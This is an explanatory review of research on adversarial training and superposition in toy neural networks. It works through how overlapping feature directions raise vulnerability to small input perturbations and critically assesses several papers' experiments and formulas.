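# Adversarial training, superposition and the cost of robustness in toy models

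## Toy models, overlapping features and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, in the way that most damages the network's output. The method mixes them into the training data and generates new ones as the network changes. It needs a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

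One proposed explanation for the lost accuracy is that robust networks represent fewer features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Researchers commonly think of features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than m features, which is called superposition, some of the directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that the presence of one feature changes the readout of another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an attacker could exploit interference, and that making a network robust might then mean giving up superposition and representing fewer features.

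This is hard to check in a real network because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had built a very small network and trained it on artificial data, so anyone can tell from its weights which features it stores and how much they overlap. Later experimenters reused it almost unchanged.

### The network

The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density, 1 − S, is the probability that a feature is active. With 100 features and S = 0.9, about ten are active at a time.

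The network squeezes these n numbers into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden space, and the network reads the feature back by taking the dot product of h with that same column. The vector b holds one adjustable constant, a bias, for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. Training minimises the squared error

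L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weight that its error carries in the loss.

In the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, each diagonal entry ‖Wᵢ‖² measures how strongly a feature is reproduced in its own output. Each off-diagonal entry Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures the interference between two features. Ideally WᵀW would be the identity matrix, but no W can achieve this because m is smaller than n.

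### Why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile

Take the ReLU away and overlap never pays. For that linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapt a known result and write the loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. Every overlap between features increases the right-hand sum, whatever its sign. However sparse the features are, the best solution is to store the m most important ones at right angles and ignore the rest.

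ReLU can prevent overlap between features from causing errors. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The network's output for an absent feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ), and the correct output is zero. If the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, ReLU outputs exactly zero. If the overlap is small and positive, a negative bias can push the sum below zero, with the same result. The bias also lowers the output when feature j is active, and trained networks partly compensate with longer weight vectors.

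This filtering works fully only when one feature is active at a time. When two are active, the interference between them affects outputs that should not be zero, so ReLU cannot remove it. Several small positive overlaps can also add up to more than the bias can cancel. Sparsity makes such collisions rare, and as S approaches 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. That limit is an idealisation, and the ten active features above are well short of it, but trained networks often arrange their features in small groups that interfere only among themselves, which makes collisions less common. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since supported part of this account in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight for very sparse inputs.

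### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2 features and m = 1 hidden dimension, with weights W = [1, −1] and no bias. The two features point in opposite directions along a line, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
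| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.72 |

The network reconstructs the input perfectly when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. If the values are equal, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input.

The alternative is to keep one feature and drop the other, W = [1, 0], with the bias set so that the output for the dropped feature is always its average. If p is the density and both features have importance 1, dropping one gives an average loss per input of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the dropped feature. The antipodal pair's average loss is p²/3, because both features are active with probability p², and both outputs are then off by the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. The antipodal pair therefore has the lower loss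 when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its loss is about nine times smaller.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the same example with features that are either on or off and a dropped feature that reads as zero. The loss is then p from dropping a feature and 2p² from sharing, and the two are equal when p is one half. Such details change the exact threshold, but the loss from dropping a feature still shrinks in proportion to p, and the loss from sharing in proportion to p². Shi and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the ReLU. The best purely linear reading of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

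### Ignored, shared or given a dimension of its own

The same calculation can include importance. If the first feature keeps importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, since a collision spoils both readings. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature one tenth as important as its neighbour therefore shares the dimension only at densities below 0.16, and above that, ignoring it gives a lower loss. With I = 10, the threshold is the same, but above it the dimension represents only the second feature and the first is dropped.

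Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size for each setting of importance (from 0.1 to 10) and density (from 0.01 to 1), and found these outcomes with sharp boundaries between them. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath found another regime through an exact calculation for the network without biases. When inputs are dense and both features are important, both weights settle near 0.71 (1/√2) with the same sign, and the network stores a blend of the two features.

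Larger networks behave similarly. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and dense inputs, the two most important features each get their own dimension and the other three are not represented. At S = 0.8, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs. At S = 0.9, all five are represented and form a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap by about +0.3, so the negative biases now help suppress interference between features.

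Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a general rule for a related network with squared activations in place of ReLU. Features can receive fractions of a dimension, and the dimensions are divided so that a small additional fraction would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares. In their model, a feature shares when its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. Here λ is the rate at which additional capacity would lower the loss for the sharing features, and k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's values concentrate in rare, large values. Features above that range get a whole dimension and features below it get none. Sparse features tend to have high kurtosis, which lowers the bottom of the range. When k is 3 or less, the range disappears and no features share dimensions.

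A network can leave out a feature even when all features are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU network on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 active per input. Narrow networks split these features into a group with weight vectors of ordinary length and a group with almost none. Every feature got a direction only above a critical width, which grows roughly as the number of active features times the logarithm of the ratio of total to active features. So even ordinary training leaves features out when the network is too narrow, and a feature's absence need not reflect anything about the feature itself.

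### Features per dimension

Since ‖Wᵢ‖² is close to 1 for a feature that the network stores and close to 0 for one that it ignores, adding these up gives a rough count of stored features. The total is the sum of all squared weights, written ‖W‖²_F. Dividing by the number of hidden dimensions gives the standard measure of superposition in these experiments:

features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m

On this measure, the antipodal pair scores 2, and any value above 1 counts as superposition. Elhage and colleagues plotted the reciprocal for networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and found that it stays at 1 and at 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. The value 1/2 corresponds to the antipodal pair. Because the measure is a sum, it can fall either because some features vanish or because many weight vectors get a little shorter.

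*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) misprints the superposition measure as ‖W‖²_F / n. In its toy model, n is the number of features (100) and m is the number of hidden units (20), so the divisor should be m. The n probably comes from the paper's background section, where it stands for dimensions. Dividing by 100 would give a score of about 1 even to a network that stored every feature, so the paper's criterion that a score above 1 means superposition would be useless. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same network but calls the 20 dimensions n and the 100 features m, so ‖W‖²_F / n is correct there.

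### What an attacker gains from overlap

An L2-bounded attack adds a perturbation δ to the input x. The attacker looks for the δ that raises the loss most while keeping its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at or below ε. The attack size ε is usually a tenth of the average input length. The network still has to return the original x, so any part of δ that reaches the output counts as error.

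In the earlier example with two features and one dimension, suppose an attacker with ε = 0.1 perturbs the input (0.8, 0). If the network has dropped the second feature, the attacker's best option is to lower x₁ to 0.7, which gives a squared error of 0.01. If the network stores the features as an antipodal pair, the attacker splits the perturbation between the two inputs, lowering x₁ by 0.07 and raising x₂ by 0.07. Both changes push h in the same direction, so the output drops to 0.66 and the squared error doubles to 0.02.

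Elhage and colleagues make the general point with a single row of WᵀW. Without superposition the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and only x₁ affects its readout. With superposition it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where their ε is a small overlap. To keep that letter for the attack size, call the overlap c. The attack then shifts the readout, before bias and ReLU, by

δ₁ + cδ₂ − cδ₃ + cδ₄ + …

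The attacker gives each δ the same sign as its entry, so that all the terms add, and a size proportional to that entry's size. If k features overlap with the first one, the total shift is ε√(1 + kc²), compared with ε without superposition.

When 100 unit-length directions are spread as evenly as 20 dimensions allow, their typical overlap is about 0.2, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. Each of the 99 other features then moves the readout by less than 0.02ε, but together they move it by about 1.8ε. The direct change to x₁ brings the total to √5·ε, or about 2.2ε. This is a factor of 5 in squared error, equal to the number of features per dimension. The match is exact for evenly spread unit-length directions, though the calculation leaves out bias and ReLU and covers only one output. It fits the measurements of Elhage and colleagues, in which vulnerability closely tracks features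 per dimension.

Negative biases are a weak defence because training fits them to the interference from ordinary inputs, where a few random overlaps partly cancel. An attacker can make the overlaps add together instead. At S = 0.9, a typical input from this model has length 1.8, so ε is about 0.18, and an evenly packed network could output 0.4 for an absent feature before the bias is applied. Gorton and Lewis write that the attacker can make the summed interference arbitrarily large, subject to the budget. This slightly overstates the effect under a fixed L2 budget, because the sum grows only with the square root of the number of overlapping features.

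The usual way to find the worst δ is to follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but a ReLU stuck at zero has no gradient, and on very sparse inputs most of them are stuck. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the best attack on each feature from its row of WᵀW and keeping the most harmful one. Gorton and Lewis object that this attack moves one output as far as possible and may be far from the worst case for the total squared error. They instead add a little noise to the input and then take a single gradient step. One step may not reach the maximum either, so their figures, if anything, understate the worst case.

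### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the loss. For each batch of inputs the procedure computes perturbed copies x_adv against the network as it currently stands, and then updates the weights to reduce

α·L(x) + (1 − α)·L(x_adv)

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 0 trains the network only on attacked inputs. Gorton and Lewis use α = 0.5, attacks one tenth the length of the input, and 150,000 training steps. Elimadi uses the same values.

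The two terms also define the two scores used to evaluate the network after training. Clean performance is the loss, or for a classifier the accuracy, on unperturbed inputs. Robust performance is the same measure on attacked inputs. The attacked loss includes the network's error on the clean input, so a network that stores almost nothing can score badly on both even if an attacker barely changes its output. Gorton and Lewis report a network's vulnerability as a ratio to that of a network without superposition, which was trained with every feature present in every input.

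The mixed loss has no term for the number of features or their overlap. Training can lower the adversarial part of the loss by dropping features, rearranging their directions or shortening the weight vectors, and more than one of these changes can reduce the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition fall under adversarial training, but they tried it only briefly.

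## The view that robustness is bought by storing fewer features

The idea is that a network must give up superposition to become robust, and that this reduces its capacity, because overlapping features let a small network roughly imitate a much larger one whose features do not overlap. Gorton and Lewis, who work at the AI company Goodfire, argue for this idea at greater length than Elhage and colleagues did.

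Elhage and colleagues presented the idea cautiously, as what someone would argue from a "superposition maximalist stance", and noted that there are compelling theories of adversarial examples that do not mention superposition. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause, mostly because it would explain many observations at once. If it is, adversarial perturbations look like noise to people because the attacker is slightly changing many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. Robust networks would then be easier to interpret because their neurons share fewer features, and adversarial training would lower clean accuracy because it takes away capacity. In a deep network, the attacker could also exploit interference at every layer, since the interference in one layer becomes part of the input to the next.

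On this view, more training data would not help. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, the best solution for sparse features uses superposition, so a model that reached it would still be vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the primary cause, the trade-off between robustness and capacity is "fundamental and unavoidable".

It is less clear how strong a prediction follows from this view. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and finds that the claim fails for wide networks and easy tasks. Elhage and colleagues made no claim that strong in their tentative paragraph.

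### Average and worst-case interference

Gorton and Lewis explain the effect by comparing what the two kinds of training minimise:

ordinary training: min over W of E[interference]
adversarial training: min over W of max over D′ of E[interference on D′]

The first average is over ordinary data. In the second line, D′ is any altered version of the data, and training has to keep interference low on the worst such version. An arrangement of features that causes little interference on typical inputs may cause a lot on inputs chosen to produce it. Gorton and Lewis describe this as an intuition rather than a derivation.

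The toy network allows a more exact version of this argument. In ordinary training, the loss of an antipodal pair shrinks with the square of the density p, because the pair makes errors only when both features are active. An attack causes error whenever the input is nonzero. Because the attack's size is a fixed fraction of the input's length, the squared error shrinks only in proportion to p, like the loss from dropping a feature. Under attack, sparsity therefore no longer makes the loss from overlap negligible by comparison.

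Suppose a feature overlaps with the others by amounts cⱼ, some positive and some negative, that roughly cancel. On ordinary inputs, the mean squared interference in its readout is about (p/3)Σcⱼ². An attacker who puts a perturbation of length ε entirely on the overlapping features can produce ε²Σcⱼ². With 100 features and an ε of one tenth of the input length, ε² is about 0.01 × 100 × p/3 = p/3, so the perturbation causes about as much squared interference in one output as the entire input normally does. This is because only about a hundredth of an ordinary input's squared length lies along the direction that harms this output, while the attacker's whole perturbation lies along it. With 10,000 features, the same relative attack would cause a hundred times the ordinary squared interference.

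### The first experiments, and the 80% attack

Elhage and colleagues tested the connection by training networks at increasing sparsity and attacking them with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

They then tried the reverse, using adversarial training to reduce superposition. To save compute, they picked a feature at random and used the analytic attack on it, computed from its row of WᵀW, instead of searching for the worst attack on each input. Superposition fell, but removing it completely took attacks of 80% of the input length. They found this unsatisfying and suggested that stronger attacks might do better, but moved on to other methods because adversarial training took a lot of compute.

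A perturbation that large is hardly a perturbation, and at first sight the result looks bad for the theory. But a simple calculation gives a figure of about that size. Take inputs so sparse that only one feature is active at a time, and let the attack be a fraction f of the input's length. A network that stores everything in antipodal pairs suffers a squared error of 2f², measured as a share of the input's squared length. A network that stores half as many features, all at right angles, suffers f² from the attack. It also loses the whole input whenever the active feature is one that it dropped, which adds 1/2 on average. The pairs have the lower loss until

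2f² = 1/2 + f²

which gives f = 0.71. This assumes that the network trains only on attacked inputs and keeps its weight vectors at full length. If clean inputs make up half of the loss, the pairs still win at attacks close to the full length of the input.

It makes sense that superposition is hard to remove entirely, because a network that drops a feature loses that feature's full value every time it appears. Dropping it helps only if an attack would otherwise do damage on that scale. At f = 0.1, the comparison is 0.02 against 0.51. Attacks of that size, which the later experiments used, can change whether the network stores one more feature only where the net benefit of storing it was already small. That is more likely in the crowded arrangements beyond pairs, where collisions on ordinary inputs already cancel much of the benefit. On this account, moderate adversarial training should reduce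 superposition but leave a good deal of it.

### Toy networks at thirty densities

Gorton and Lewis ran the experiment more extensively. They trained 30 networks with n = 100 features, m = 20 hidden dimensions and equal importance for every feature, at logarithmically spaced densities from 1.0 to 0.1. They then trained a second set at the same densities on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. They used the one-step gradient attack for most of their results.

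The ordinary networks largely matched the toy model's theory. As density fell, superposition began at about 0.59, close to the threshold of 4/7 (0.57) below which, in the two-feature case, storing both features as an antipodal pair works better than dropping one. Features per dimension then levelled off at the value for antipodal pairs and rose again below a density of about 0.25. Vulnerability increased with sparsity and with features per dimension.

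The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 under the analytic attack of Elhage and colleagues. Much of this correlation follows mathematically, because the strength of the analytic attack equals the number of features per dimension when features are evenly spread and of unit length. The gradient attack is a better test because it does not use the overlaps between features directly.

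Adversarial training lowered both features per dimension and vulnerability at a given sparsity. Elimadi later reproduced the fall in features per dimension at four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90, and found that the gap between ordinary and robust networks widened as sparsity rose. Gorton and Lewis say their result is, to their knowledge, the first demonstration that robustness affects superposition, although the brief experiment with random-feature attacks had already suggested this. They also report signs of the same effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier.

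To see what the attacks were doing, Gorton and Lewis drew one ordinary and one robust network as graphs, with a node for each feature and lines whose thickness showed the squared overlap between two features. In the ordinary network, a clean input activated a few features that hardly interfered with one another, while an attacked input activated many features that interfered with one another. In the robust network, both kinds of input produced similarly sparse patterns. The average off-diagonal entry of WᵀW was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

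We would expect this result if the attack works through overlap, but it comes from a single pair of networks. The halved interference also does not show that the features moved apart, because shortening every weight vector by 30% would halve the overlaps without changing any angles.

### Results that the amount of overlap does not explain

Gorton and Lewis found a marked dip in vulnerability to the gradient attack where networks switch to antipodal pairs, and they do not explain it. Vulnerability would instead rise steadily with features per dimension if it depended only on how much superposition a network has.

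The ReLU may be part of the reason. Any attack on the hidden value of an antipodal pair raises one output and pushes the other below zero, where the ReLU removes it. On an empty input with no biases, this always removes half of the squared disturbance. With three features spread evenly around a plane, an attack towards one of them leaves two thirds of the squared disturbance in the outputs. No evenly spread arrangement can reduce the share left by the worst attack below the one half that antipodal pairs achieve, because the shares left by an attack and its reverse add up to one.

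This only partly explains the dip. It explains why pairs should be less vulnerable than other arrangements with as many features per dimension, but not why vulnerability would drop below that of networks with fewer features per dimension.

Another surprise was that ordinary and adversarially trained networks with the same sparsity had strikingly similar geometry, even though the robust networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis judged this similarity by eye, from graphs of the networks. It is also in tension with their suggestion, about the single pair of networks above, that adversarial training reorganised the geometry to block the attacks. Elimadi found that the features kept by robust networks cluster near antipodal interference, but also leaves open why the geometry survives.

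Finally, robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can have the same number of features per dimension and still differ in vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that vulnerability depends on how the features overlap as well as how much.

An example from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, supports the conjecture. They study small classifiers in which each class has its own direction in the hidden space, so the classes play the part of features. Take two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions:

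| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 |

An attacker who wants to turn class 1 into class 2 pushes the hidden values along the difference between their directions, (−1, 1). The best perturbation changes each input in proportion to the dot product of its class direction with that difference. For class 3, this dot product is 0 in network A, so changing the third input doesn't help the attacker. In network B it is −√2, so the attacker changes the third input more than either of the others.

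The difference affects the strength of the attack as well as its shape. If the attacker can change all three inputs, a perturbation of length ε shifts the margin between classes 1 and 2 by 1.4ε in network A and by 2ε in network B. Yet both networks have 1.5 features per dimension, and their overlaps are the same size and differ only in the sign of one.

The lines in Gorton and Lewis's graphs show squared overlaps, so networks A and B would produce identical graphs. Adversarial training could therefore make a network harder to attack by changing which overlaps are positive and which are negative, without changing the graph. Nobody has shown that this happens in the robust toy networks, but it would explain how they can be more robust while having similar geometry. Comparing the signed entries of WᵀW would be enough to check.

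### Does superposition cause vulnerability, or the reverse?

Gorton and Lewis claim that superposition and adversarial vulnerability each affect the other. When they change sparsity to increase superposition, vulnerability also rises. Adversarial training, which they use to make the models more robust, reduces superposition.

The first direction is hard to establish because they cannot set superposition directly. They set sparsity instead and treat it as an instrumental variable, which in statistics is something an experimenter can use to move a suspected cause. An instrumental variable supports a causal conclusion only if it affects the outcome through that cause alone. Sparsity does not meet this condition, because it also changes the inputs that the network trains on and the attacker perturbs. Elhage and colleagues had made a related point about a different toy network, that losses at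 different sparsities are not comparable because they measure performance on different tasks.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the problem but argue that it should work against their finding. When fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open, and an attacker has fewer ways to affect the output. Sparser data should therefore make networks look more robust, but the networks in the experiment were more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis argue that the true effect of superposition is, if anything, larger than the one they measured.

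The reply is reasonable, and the attack size also supports it, because it is a tenth of the average input length and so shrinks from about 0.58 at density 1.0 to about 0.18 at density 0.1. But the argument covers only the side effects that someone has thought of. Sparsity also changes the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors, and nobody has worked out in which direction those changes affect the result.

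Their second reply is that adversarial training changes superposition without changing the underlying data, and the same trend still appears. This is weaker support than it seems, because adversarial training directly reduces vulnerability and would do so even if superposition were irrelevant. Both changes could be separate effects of the same training. The extra robustness of the robust networks suggests that at least some of the improvement comes from something that features per dimension does not measure.

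Other methods change superposition more cleanly. Elhage and colleagues note that penalizing the size of the hidden activations easily removes it from these toy networks, but raises the loss. An experimenter could vary that penalty, or the number of hidden dimensions, while keeping the data fixed, and then measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis did not run either experiment.

Stevinson and colleagues come closer to such a test. In their task, each input contains evidence for n classes, and a network with m hidden dimensions has to name the class with the most evidence. The true answer is easy to recompute after any perturbation, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the true answer alone. They kept the width fixed and added classes. The robust accuracies at an attack size of 0.2 were:

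| Classes per dimension | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Adding classes also changes the task, since another class is then more likely to score close to the top one. Comparing the two columns helps separate these effects. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network is far more robust despite having more classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. Extra width might still help for reasons other than reduced overlap, but the top row gives no sign of it. In that row, where there is no superposition, the wider network with more classes does slightly worse.

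Two further experiments support the same conclusion. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and none of the 1,000 attempts at each attack size succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest while the others overlapped. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change that class's inputs.

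Compared with the sparsity experiments, this is better evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary, and an attacker will use whatever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They leave the opposite direction, how adversarial training affects feature geometry, to future work.

Toy models give fairly direct evidence that adversarial training lowers the number of features per dimension when the underlying data is unchanged. Three groups of experimenters have now observed this. But their experiments changed the training procedure, so they do not establish that every method of making a network robust would have the same effect, or that the network becomes robust because its features overlap less.

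## The view that adversarial training drops the features an attacker can erase

If adversarial training makes a network store fewer features, the argument from capacity gives no reason why it would drop one feature rather than another. Elimadi, an independent researcher, proposed in an August 2026 preprint that it drops the features an attacker can easily corrupt. On this account, superposition falls as a by-product, because fewer features have to fit into the same dimensions.

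This view uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A robust feature still helps predict the right label after the worst permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues found good evidence that such features exist in image data. They perturbed training images slightly so that an ordinary classifier put them in another class, then labelled the images with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new classifier trained on these images did well on the original test set. They also built a training set restricted to the features that a robust classifier uses, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. So removing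 non-robust features can be enough to give a good deal of robustness.

Researchers disagree about how much of adversarial vulnerability non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for such examples.

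### Dropping among identical features

Elimadi first repeated Gorton and Lewis's experiment at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. A feature counted as dropped when its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. At all four sparsities, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one.

This explanation fits the experiment poorly. All 100 features have the same distribution and importance, so there is no separate class of non-robust features to drop. The attacker also could not have erased any of them, because the attack size is between 0.30 and 0.42 and an active feature always has a value of at least 0.78. Adversarial training still dropped extra features, so something else must explain the fall in superposition here, which is the same fall that Gorton and Lewis found.

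A defender could answer that features which start out alike may end up unequally robust. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature in a classifier can be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle if it interferes with them. But a defender who says this gives up most of the theory. If overlap makes a feature non-robust, then overlap explains why adversarial training drops it, which is the view that Elimadi set out to explain.

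Elimadi reports that the dropped features had worse interference than the kept ones. Interference is measured for each feature by scaling its direction to length 1 and summing its dot products with all the other directions. Kept features scored close to −1 on average, and dropped features scored higher. Elimadi interprets −1 as a sign of an antipodal pair.

However, any set of directions that sum to 0, such as a triangle or a pentagon, gives the same score. The dot products of one direction with the whole set sum to 0, and its product with itself is 1, so its products with the others sum to −1. A random direction would score about 0 against the same set. The directions of the dropped features may be close to random, since their weight vectors are less than a hundredth of the normal length. The gap between kept and dropped features could therefore appear even if interference didn't affect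 which features were dropped. A fairer test would measure interference earlier in training, before those weight vectors had shrunk so far.

The printed formula for the measure is also wrong. It uses WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units, but the overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. The surrounding text describes a total for each feature, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the experiment. Readers cannot check this because the preprint includes only the code that generates the data.

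The choice of sparsities and the lack of reported repeat runs also limit the comparison with earlier work. Elimadi chose the four sparsities because the adversarially trained network consistently drops more features there. Up to S = 0.7 both networks drop most features, and from S = 0.98 both keep all of them. The extra dropping "at every sparsity" therefore applies only to a range chosen because it shows the effect.

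Elimadi's data also differ from those of Elhage and colleagues, whose active features take any value from 0 to 1. Elimadi's code draws a number between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds S, so at S = 0.9 every active feature lies between 0.9 and 1. Two active features in an antipodal pair then cancel almost completely. For these data, a pair beats dropping a feature only below a density of about 0.37, compared with 4/7 in the earlier calculation. This helps explain why Elimadi saw little reason for superposition at sparsities where Gorton and Lewis had already found it. The same S therefore describes different conditions in the two papers.

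### Thirty strong features and seventy weak ones

Elimadi's other experiment builds the two classes into the data. The code picks 30 features at random as the robust ones and multiplies them by 6. It multiplies the other 70, the non-robust ones, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsities, while the ordinary network dropped none at S = 0.88 and 0.90.

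That is a remarkably clean match, but the size of the attack goes a long way towards guaranteeing it. The attack size is a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features supply nearly all of that length. Working it out from the printed code gives:

| Sparsity S | Attack size ε | Largest possible weak feature | Typical length of all active weak features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.35 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
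| 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

At every sparsity, the attacker can erase all the weak features on a typical input at once with most of its budget left. An active strong feature has a size of at least about 4.7, so the attacker cannot erase even one.

The weak features can fairly be called non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Their definitions apply to features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so a small amplitude does not make a feature non-robust by itself. Whether it is non-robust depends on how far the attack can move it relative to its normal variation. At S = 0.9, the attack can move a weak feature by about 16 standard deviations and a strong one by about half of one. The gap between the two is so wide that the experiment cannot show how erasable a feature has to be before adversarial training drops it.

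Elimadi's description of robust features as strong and non-robust ones as dense comes from *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024). Li and Li model an image as a set of patches. A few patches show a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many show a weak, non-robust one, such as its texture. They prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones.

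That proof relies on the assumption that the weak patches together outweigh the strong ones, even after each patch's strength is raised to the third power or higher. In Elimadi's data, weak features also outnumber strong ones, but the strong ones outweigh them. The cubes of the scaling factors add up to 6,480 for the strong features and 0.56 for the weak ones. Weak features carry 0.26% of the average squared input, so the network loses almost nothing by ignoring them. In Li and Li's model, adversarial training suppresses the features that an ordinary classifier mostly relies on. Li and Li also choose an attack about as strong as the weak features, but they state this as an assumption of the theory.

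The code's data function randomly splits the features into strong and weak each time it runs. If training had called it for each batch, a feature could have been strong in one batch and weak in the next, and no network could have dropped the right 70 features. Presumably Elimadi called it once per run, which fits the results plot, where each sparsity has its own true split. Anyone who reuses the code would need to hold the split constant during training.

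### Amplitude and importance

Multiplying a feature by a constant also changes how much its errors count. Write the scaled feature as xᵢ = aᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is its value before scaling. Then

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² = aᵢ² (uᵢ − x′ᵢ/aᵢ)²

and aᵢ² appears where the importance Iᵢ would be. It is 36 for the strong features and 0.04 for the weak ones, a ratio of 900. The experiment that shows adversarial training dropping erasable features therefore also shows it dropping unimportant ones.

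Low importance could be enough on its own. The previous section compared a network of antipodal pairs with one that keeps only half of the features, at right angles. Suppose now that all features have the same size, but one member of each pair has importance 1 and the other has importance I. An attack of a fraction f of the input's length costs the network of pairs 2f², as before. Dropping the less important features reduces that to f² but loses I/2 on average, on clean and attacked inputs alike. With an equal mix of the two kinds of input, the losses are

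keep the pairs: f²
drop the less important features: f²/2 + I/2

so keeping the pairs pays only when I is above f². For f = 0.1 the threshold is 1/100, and Elimadi's weak features, at 1/900, are far below it. In this calculation the attack is much too small to erase anything.

Scaling is not quite the same as importance, however, and the difference favours Elimadi. An unimportant feature of full size disturbs its partner badly whenever both are active. By the rule for two features in one dimension, a feature with 1/900 of its partner's importance should share only at densities below about 0.002, so ordinary training should ignore it at all of Elimadi's sparsities. A feature of small amplitude disturbs a strong partner by no more than its own small value. Sharing then pays at densities up to about a third, which fits the ordinary network that dropped none of the weak features at S = 0.88 and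 0.90. (It fits only loosely, because 70 weak features cannot all have a strong partner to themselves, and the cut-off of 0.01 counts even a barely stored feature as kept.)

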